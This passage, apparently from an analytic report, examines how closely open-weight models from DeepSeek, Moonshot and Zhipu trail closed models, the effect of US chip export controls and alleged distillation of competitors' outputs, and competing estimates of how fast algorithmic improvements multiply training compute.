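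*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports tests on small models in which Muon won all 20 comparisons that used the same amount of data. When compared by training time, Adam was ahead on language because the standard Muon program spent over half of that time on its own calculation. That share should be smaller in large runs, where each step processes far more text, so the result doesn't show that DeepSeek or Moonshot were wrong to choose Muon.

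Developers with little money could also test Muon themselves. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a family of open Portuguese language models, compared Muon with Adam on about 25 billion tokens, found that training was steadier with Muon, and adopted it.

#### Improvements that came back

Combining published ideas took work. A model that Zhipu trained with both Muon and DeepSeek's latent attention scored 48.9 on a set of reasoning tasks, while one with ordinary shared keys and values scored 53.3. Applying Muon to each attention head separately raised the score to 51.8. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a DeepSeek report from September, adopts the same change and cites Zhipu's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as also reporting better results with it. DeepSeek thus gained an improvement from a competitor that was using its attention method.

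Copying also took less training. In September 2025 DeepSeek published sparse attention, in which a small component selects the earlier tokens worth attending to. Zhipu used it in GLM-5 five months later. DeepSeek had converted an existing model to sparse attention with 943.7 billion tokens of further training, but Zhipu needed only about 20 billion.

By then DeepSeek was about to abandon latent attention. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead merges the stored entries of neighbouring tokens, while keeping GRPO and small experts and adopting Muon. For a text of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 10 percent of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token for attention over the whole text, compared with roughly 70,000 for V3. LMSYS announced in *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) that open-source software could run and further train V4 on the day of its release.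 Other developers can copy each published method, but by the time they finish a model that uses it, DeepSeek may have a better method.

### How far behind are open models?

According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. This means a publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score on a combined set of tests 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

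Other measures give somewhat longer gaps:

| Measure | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Combined test scores, Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Average gap on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks | September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Length of tasks that models can complete, Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The cybersecurity figure, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, suggests that open models have caught up less in specialised work than on general tests. Models with the same score may also differ in usefulness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that drove the rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue.

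All these gaps compare models the public can use. Closed companies have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between developers may be larger. A short gap also doesn't prove that the methods are equally efficient, since an open developer could have reached the same score by using more compute or training on a competitor's outputs.

### Do better methods replace chips?

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The first rules set limits on both processing power and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's processing power but slower connections. The government banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, after Chinese companies had bought large numbers of them.

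V3's design suits such chips well. DeepSeek sent each token to experts on no more than four machines, and wrote its own software to keep data moving while the chips calculated. Allen considers this strong evidence that the company did train V3 on H800s. He doesn't think it proves that DeepSeek owned no other chips, because by early 2024 smugglers were bringing banned H100s into China on a large scale.

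Some commentators thought V3 showed that clever methods could make up for a shortage of chips and that the export controls had failed. Amodei and Rhodium Group replied that efficiency makes every chip more valuable. American companies can also adopt DeepSeek's methods, and will use them to train better models with the chips they already have.

Suppose an American developer has 100,000 chips and a Chinese one has 10,000. If the Chinese developer finds a 4x compute multiplier and keeps it secret, the American lead in effective computing power falls from 10x to 2.5x. If it publishes the method and both use it, they have the equivalent of 400,000 and 40,000 chips, and the lead is 10x again. By publishing, DeepSeek gave up most of the relative advantage its methods could have given it.

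But the smaller developer's effective compute has still quadrupled. Published multipliers do little to undermine export controls if the aim is to keep American companies ahead, but each one makes it harder to stop China from ever building a model with a particular dangerous ability, because it lowers the number of chips required. The two sides are often arguing about different aims. The balance would favour large American developers more if some multipliers grow with scale, as certain experiments suggest.

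Amodei expected the difference in chips to matter more over time. He thought that China could hide purchases worth $1 billion but not $100 billion, and that by 2026 or 2027 the best models would need millions of chips. So far, the gap between released models hasn't widened as this might suggest. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. This is weak evidence against the export controls, because nobody knows how much smaller the gap would have been without them. Chinese companies may also have relied on smuggled chips or American models to reach their scores.

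Export controls also encourage China to develop its own chips. Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to seven kinds of Chinese chip, including Huawei's. Allen worried that enthusiasm for DeepSeek's open models could help Huawei improve its software, whose weakness had been a reason for developers to prefer Nvidia.

### Copying through outputs

In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms of use forbid using those outputs to build a competitor. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed just over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek.

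DeepSeek replied to the first accusation in a version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. The company denied having trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages in V3's training data contained text written by those models and that V3 might have learned from it indirectly. Critics of the accusations pointed out that American companies had themselves trained on people's writing without asking.

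Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the accusers hold the account records and DeepSeek hasn't released its data. But the alleged copying would be far too small to replace pretraining. If each of the 150,000 exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million tokens, or 0.002 percent of the text used to pretrain V3. R1's largest fine-tuning stage, however, used only about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 good ones could noticeably improve a model at that stage.

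Such copying, or distillation, can pass on a great deal of ability, as DeepSeek showed with its own models. Guo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on R1's answers, and it solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics contest. When they instead repeated DeepSeek's method of large-scale reinforcement learning on a model of that size, it solved only 47.0 percent.

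A developer that copies a model's answers doesn't learn how the model was made. Claude's replies don't describe its optimiser, attention design or training rewards. OpenAI's o1 didn't show users its full reasoning, so its outputs couldn't have given DeepSeek complete examples to imitate. In GRPO, the rewards for mathematics and programming come from checking answers, which doesn't require a teacher model. Latent attention and 8-bit training had to come from DeepSeek's own work or other people's research.

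Distillation may therefore partly explain why the gap in test scores is narrow, but it can't explain the methods in DeepSeek's papers. Other developers have since used those methods in their own models and could measure the savings themselves.

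## Measuring how much algorithms multiply compute

Researchers measure the multiplier of one method, such as Muon, by training two sets of models that differ only in that method. A decade of progress is harder to measure because developers made hundreds of changes while their budgets grew enormously, and nobody trained a 2012 design with a 2023 budget. Estimates of algorithmic progress in language models range from less than 2x a year to 60x a year. Much of this range arises because researchers measured different things, and the rest comes from limited data.

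### Retraining old image classifiers

The simplest approach is to train old and new designs to the same result and count the operations each one needs. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition. They trained about 15 published classifiers, mostly from public example code, until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, whose top five guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of ImageNet's test pictures. EfficientNet, a design from 2019, reached that accuracy with 44 times less compute than AlexNet had needed in 2012.

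Over seven years, the compute required halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.68x a year. Moore's law, under which chip density doubles every two years, would have given an 11x gain over the same period. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations.

Small choices in the set-up change the result considerably. AlexNet needed 90 passes to reach its final accuracy but came within half a percentage point of it after 62. If Hernandez and Brown had stopped it there, they would have measured a gain of 30x. For the newer designs, they lowered the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps, which alone often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4.

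The rate differed between tasks. In translation, the transformer matched a 2014 system three years later with 61 times less compute. Hernandez and Brown also thought their method missed the largest gains, because it measures only the compute saved after a system first reaches a result. It therefore leaves out AlexNet's own gain over earlier methods, which might have needed vastly more compute to reach the same result.

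### Fitting a formula to published results

Retraining is expensive, and it works only for designs whose code still runs. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) instead collected the published accuracy, compute and training data of more than a hundred ImageNet classifiers. They fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, both of which grow by a constant factor each year as methods improve. In the best fit, effective compute doubled every nine months, which is 2.5x growth a year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time was 4 to 25 months.

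The fitted formula also shows why a single rate can mislead. The halving time depends on the accuracy that the old and new methods must reach:

| Target accuracy (first guess correct) | Halving time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 7.7 months | 2.9x |
| 80 percent | 6.7 months | 3.5x |
| 88 percent | 0.67 months | About 250,000x |

Early designs could reach 60 percent with a moderate amount of extra compute. To reach 88 percent, they would have needed vastly more, if they could get there at all, so the yearly gain becomes very large. The last row therefore reflects the limits of old designs more than the speed of research.

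Erdil and Besiroglu also divided the credit for improvement between algorithms, compute and data. The split depends on the order in which the changes are assumed to happen, since a better algorithm may add more once compute is plentiful. They therefore averaged over every possible order, a technique from game theory called Shapley values. Algorithms accounted for between 25 and 70 percent of the improvement, depending on which two models they compared. The share was highest in the early years, before budgets rose sharply.

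### Language models and the eight-month halving

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same approach to text. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on standard collections of Wikipedia articles and news. Their starting point was the formula from the Chinchilla paper, with two additions:

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

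N_eff = N · e^(gt) and D_eff = D · e^(ht)

N and D are the actual parameters and training tokens, t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the rates at which better methods increase the effective value of each. Because compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate g + h. In the preferred fit, it doubled every 8.4 months, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions of the formula gave a doubling time of 7.8 months. The usual summary is that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year.

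This trend, extrapolated over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, gives a total gain of about 22,000x. Later papers often quote that number, sometimes for the period from 2012, but nobody observed it. Ho and colleagues report that no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000x gain. They also estimate that actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so compute contributed more than algorithms did.

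When they let the formula treat transformers separately, they estimated that the transformer multiplied compute by 7.2x, with an interval of 3.3x to 46x. That is far below the 61x for translation, and it is an average over models of very different sizes.

A more basic problem is the formula's assumption that every developer has equally good methods at any date. Companies with more chips may also have better algorithms, or worse ones, and the estimate then counts some of the effect of algorithms as an effect of compute, or the reverse. The economist Parker Whitfill worked out how large the error could be. According to Epoch AI's essay, whose author led the 2024 study, growth might be as much as nine times slower than the study found. With updated data, the confidence interval for the yearly gain runs from 1.5x to 64x.

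### Taking a modern transformer apart

If compute needs really fell 22,000-fold, it should be possible to name the ideas responsible. Gundlach and colleagues tried to do so with experiments. They started from a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

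| Change | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each step instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW, a variant of Adam, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of word order instead of sine waves | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU, a newer feed-forward function | 1.17x |
| A simpler form of normalisation (RMSNorm) | 1.09x |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Under 1.05x |

None of these changes reaches 2x on its own, and their gains don't simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9x gain from an LSTM to the complete modern transformer. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the step from LSTM to transformer, had predicted 21.7x. For the changes made after 2017, the prediction was 3.55x and the measured gain was 1.33x.

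Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by comparing the transformer to a car. A Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one component from a finished design therefore exaggerates its contribution. This explanation is plausible, but the size of the shortfall depends on the measurement. The 1.33x figure comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. The combined gain after 2017 was 2.7x when measured from individual training runs, much closer to the prediction.

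The team then included estimates from other people's papers for ideas that are hard to test in small models: 2x for mixtures of experts, 3x for better data and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product, 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, is about 76x. That leaves a factor of 290 between the combined gain from the named ideas in small models and the 22,000x from the statistical trend.

### When a multiplier grows with compute

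The missing factor could come from ideas that work better at larger scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes on web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They fitted a scaling law to each design's best results.

The comparison uses the reducible loss, the part of the loss above the floor that no model can get under. Suppose the old method's reducible loss is aC^(−α) when trained with compute C, and the new method's is bC′^(−β) when trained with compute C′. The two perform equally well when

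aC^(−α) = bC′^(−β)

Solving for the new method's compute gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β)

The multiplier is the old compute divided by the new:

M(C) = C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the exponent on C is zero, so the multiplier is the same at every scale and the two scaling laws are parallel lines on a graph with logarithmic axes. If β is larger, the new method's line is steeper and the multiplier grows with compute.

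For the LSTM, the experiments gave a = 39.7 and α = 0.067. For the modern transformer they gave b = 86.2 and β = 0.093. The exponent on C is therefore 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, and the formula gives:

| LSTM compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Transformer compute for the same loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 3.36 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7x |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.12 | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | 49x |
| 10²² | 1.33 | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 340x |

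Each thousandfold rise in compute makes the transformer's advantage about seven times larger. The two lines cross near 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM should be the better design. These constants are rounded, so the results only roughly match the paper's. The paper's figures are 7.9x at a reducible loss of 3.4, 29x at 2.5, and about 77x at the compute levels of 2017.

The multipliers from the smaller changes, by contrast, appear to be about the same at every scale the team tested. When the team put older components back into the transformer, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. Replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent also left the exponent nearly unchanged.

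### From 76x to 3,360x

Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. Multipliers combine by multiplication, so the way to divide the credit is by logarithms:

| Source of gain | Multiplier in 2023 | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72 percent |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and text | 3.7x | 16 percent |
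| Everything else, including mixtures of experts | 2.6x | 12 percent |
| Total | About 3,360x | 100 percent |

Two published ideas account for 88 percent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. In this reconstruction, progress came mostly from two large changes, which helped more each year as developers added chips, rather than from a steady stream of small improvements.

A gain of 3,360x over the 11 years from 2012 works out to 2.1x a year, compared with 2.8x in the statistical study. Gundlach and colleagues describe the remaining gap as a factor of 6.5 and suggest that better data and untested ideas could explain it. That factor understates the gap, because the statistical study's 22,000x covered only nine years. An eight-month halving time sustained for 11 years would give about 93,000x, nearly 30 times the reconstructed total.

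### Progress of 63 percent a year, or none

Scale dependence has an odd consequence for any yearly rate. Suppose a company's researchers discover nothing, but every year it retrains the same design, a transformer with a mixture of experts, with about four times as much compute.

The design's multiplier relative to an LSTM keeps rising because the LSTM falls further behind at each new budget. The rounded constants above give a rise of roughly 50 to 75 percent a year, depending on whether the fourfold growth applies to the LSTM's compute or the transformer's. The paper's figure is 63 percent. But if the company compares the same models with an ordinary transformer that uses all its parameters for every token, the multiplier stays at 2x, so measured progress is zero.

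Both measurements are correct. The rate against the LSTM measures how much compute the old design would need today, but it doesn't predict how much the next year's research will add. A company that held its compute constant and planned on gains of 63 percent a year would overestimate its progress.

### How far the small experiments reach

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. The final runs took three days on eight GPUs. By the 6ND rule, the biggest transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 requires extrapolating the fitted lines across nearly five powers of ten in compute.

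Small errors in slope become large over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The transformer and Chinchilla accounted for most of the gain across that range. The evidence that a few scale-dependent ideas dominated is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the 3,360x total.

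These results may be off in either direction. Researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better tuning might make the LSTM's line steeper. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, which may hide part of the transformers' advantage, because they are especially good at using long passages. Earlier studies also disagree about whether architecture changes the exponent. A 2021 study of speech models found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs, while others found that architecture hardly mattered.

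Another weak point in the reconstruction is its constant 2x gain for mixtures of experts. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that estimates 7x at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both, the gain keeps growing with compute. If either study is right, mixtures of experts belong in the table as a third large scale-dependent idea.

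The experiments also cover no methods from after 2023 and don't test training data or reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks the gain from reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model must already solve some problems before training can reward it for solving them, but nobody has measured how reinforcement learning's multiplier changes with compute.

### Catching up at 16x to 60x a year

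MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a far higher rate. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. It analysed models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on a combined set of tests, it picked out the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through their release dates and compute.

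The median of these lines fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted by judgement fell almost 60-fold, meaning the compute needed for a given score halved every two months. MIRI's overall guess for the following year was 20x, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 200x.

Lines drawn through so few points can be badly wrong. Epoch AI notes that, for one score, the line showed the training compute needed falling 30,000-fold a year. It also compares OpenAI's GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4, which came out about a month earlier, performed similarly and used roughly five times the training compute. A fivefold fall each month would be a 244-million-fold fall (5¹²) over a year. The rate is that high because xAI used a lot of compute for the result it got, not because AI methods improved that fast.

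The larger difference from the earlier studies is that MIRI measured catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. A developer that is catching up can use distillation, and MIRI's estimates count only the compute of the copy. MIRI's measure also includes training after pretraining, which Ho and colleagues deliberately left out, and it uses tests that developers may have prepared for. A catch-up rate of 16x and a pretraining rate of 3x could therefore both be correct.

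### The case that the exponential is mostly an artefact

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, argues instead that, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla's correction, improvements to the core training method since 2018 probably add up to less than 10x, or about 30 percent a year. The author admits to having no experience training language models and relies heavily on Gundlach's results.

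The essay uses a simple example to challenge the eight-month halving. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times at the scale of 2025. A statistical study would report another tenfold gain over those seven years, even if nobody had changed the transformer. This is the same effect as the 63 percent above. The objection is sound, but it shows only that a trend can arise without new ideas, not that this one did.

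The essay also disputes Amodei's guess of 4x a year. Over seven years, that would compound to about 16,000x, which the author finds impossible to explain with known ideas. One suggested explanation is double counting. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60 percent busy, then buys many more, and utilization falls to 40 percent. Its engineers fix the software and bring it back to 60 percent. They might record a compute multiplier of 1.5x, but they have only made the new chips as useful as the old ones. Anyone who counts both the extra chips and the 1.5x has counted part of the gain twice. This criticism doesn't apply to estimates that count operations. Amodei also offered his figure as a guess about the present, so extending it over seven years may be unfair to him.

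The essay uses nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, as a check. In 2019, training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000. Nanochat trains a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. The author attributes 6x of this to cheaper hardware, 5x to better training methods, 2.5x to software that uses the chips better and 8x to better data. These four factors are guesses, but the total is real, and it shows that cost can easily halve every nine months even when algorithms improve only modestly.

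### How much comes from data

Statistical studies usually count any improvement that compute can't explain as algorithmic progress, including gains from better training text. Beren (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data accounted for most of this measured progress, but also saw signs that new methods such as latent attention and Muon had begun to matter more.

Patel and Han tested the idea in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a representative open training recipe, starting with GPT-2's, and a representative public text collection. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave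 a compute multiplier of 12.0x, while changing the recipe over the same period gave 3.7x.

The recipe and data gains overlap when measured in compute. Changing both together gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0x and 3.7x would give 44x. Gundlach and colleagues had found a similar shortfall when they combined changes to the architecture. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores.

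The 2019 collection resembled GPT-2's training text and held only about 9 billion tokens. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to pick out pages that improve a model. Such filtering probably helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for useless material. A large model needs so much text that, after strict filtering, it would have to be trained on the same pages many times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until training on all the data worked best. So the 12x figure is good evidence for small models but only weak evidence for frontier ones.

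The recipe's 3.7x may also understate the value of better recipes. Patel and Han point out that many architecture changes keep large training runs from breaking down or let a model handle longer texts. These changes make a bigger compute budget usable, a benefit that a test at a small fixed budget can't detect. Their choice of tests also matters. One widely used training collection that included legal opinions, patents and computer code did worse than the 2019 text, presumably because the test questions were about everyday English prose.

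Some improvements in data spread as easily as the transformer architecture did, because a paper can describe a filtering method and anyone can download a public collection. But answers that a company buys from human experts stay with the company. If private data of this kind supplies much of the recent gain, a developer gets only part of the benefit from reading a competitor's paper.

### Which disagreements are real

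The yearly rates look incompatible until one sees what each holds fixed:

| Estimate | What the researchers compared | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Operations to reach AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.68x |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Published image classifiers, fitted trend | 2.5x |
| Ho and colleagues | Published language models, fitted trend in loss | 2.8x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Named ideas, as budgets grew to 10²² FLOP | 2.1x |
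| Dwarkesh Podcast | Recipes and data together, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57x |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach a test score, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x |

The gap between 1.57x and 2.1x could come entirely from the amount of compute. The lower estimate holds compute fixed at a low level, while the higher one lets it grow and so includes the transformer's advantage, which increases with compute. The gap between 2.8x and 16x comes mostly from distillation, reasoning training and the choice of tests. More data wouldn't close these gaps, because the estimates measure different things.

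Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers don't know whether the transformer's line stays steeper than the LSTM's all the way to 10²² FLOP, whether mixtures of experts have a constant multiplier, or whether data still matters more than architecture in a frontier model. Experiments at larger scale could settle all three questions, but the companies that could best afford to run them rarely publish the results.

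An Epoch AI author estimates that total algorithmic progress, including training after pretraining, is around 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x, but says this estimate might change from one day to the next. For pretraining alone, most of the evidence fits a gain of 2x to 3x a year at the frontier and a smaller gain for developers whose budgets stay small.

### Who gains from a published idea

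As Pilz, Heim and Brown argue, a published idea with a constant multiplier widens access while the leaders keep their lead. Suppose a small developer has a thousandth of a large one's compute and its budget never grows. To reach the large developer's current level, it needs better methods to make up a factor of 1,000. That takes between six and seven years at 2.8x a year, between 20 months and two and a half years at MIRI's rates, and 15 years at the 1.57x a year measured with small fixed budgets. The fast rates assume that the small developer can learn from the large one's models as well as its papers, so a company could slow it down by restricting access to model outputs, without hiding any method.

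Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers gain more from new algorithms than small ones do. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have multiplied effective compute by only about 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would have brought. At 2023 compute budgets, the multiplier was in the thousands. In the worked example, a developer that had used 10¹⁹ FLOP on an LSTM could get the same result from a transformer with 1/49 of the compute, while one that had used 10²² FLOP needed only 1/340.

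But developers tend to spend such savings on better models, and the picture is then less one-sided. The same fitted lines give the reducible loss when each developer keeps its full budget and switches to the transformer:

| Budget (FLOP) | With an LSTM | With a transformer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.12 | 1.47 | 0.64, or 30 percent |
| 10²² | 1.33 | 0.78 | 0.56, or 42 percent |

The large developer cuts its loss by a larger percentage, but the small one cuts it by a larger absolute amount. Which matters more depends on how loss translates into useful abilities, and there is no agreed formula for that. So the finding that large developers gain more holds for compute saved, but not necessarily for everything a model can do.

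Scale also affects who can find an idea. An idea that helps only in large runs may look mediocre in a small experiment, and a university group might discard it. A large company's paper can give such a group evidence it couldn't have produced itself, though the group may not have the compute to benefit. Competitors with more compute have less need of someone else's paper to discover a scale-dependent idea. As Forethought argues, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at the budgets of 2026, so a company training at that scale could hardly miss the transformer's advantage.
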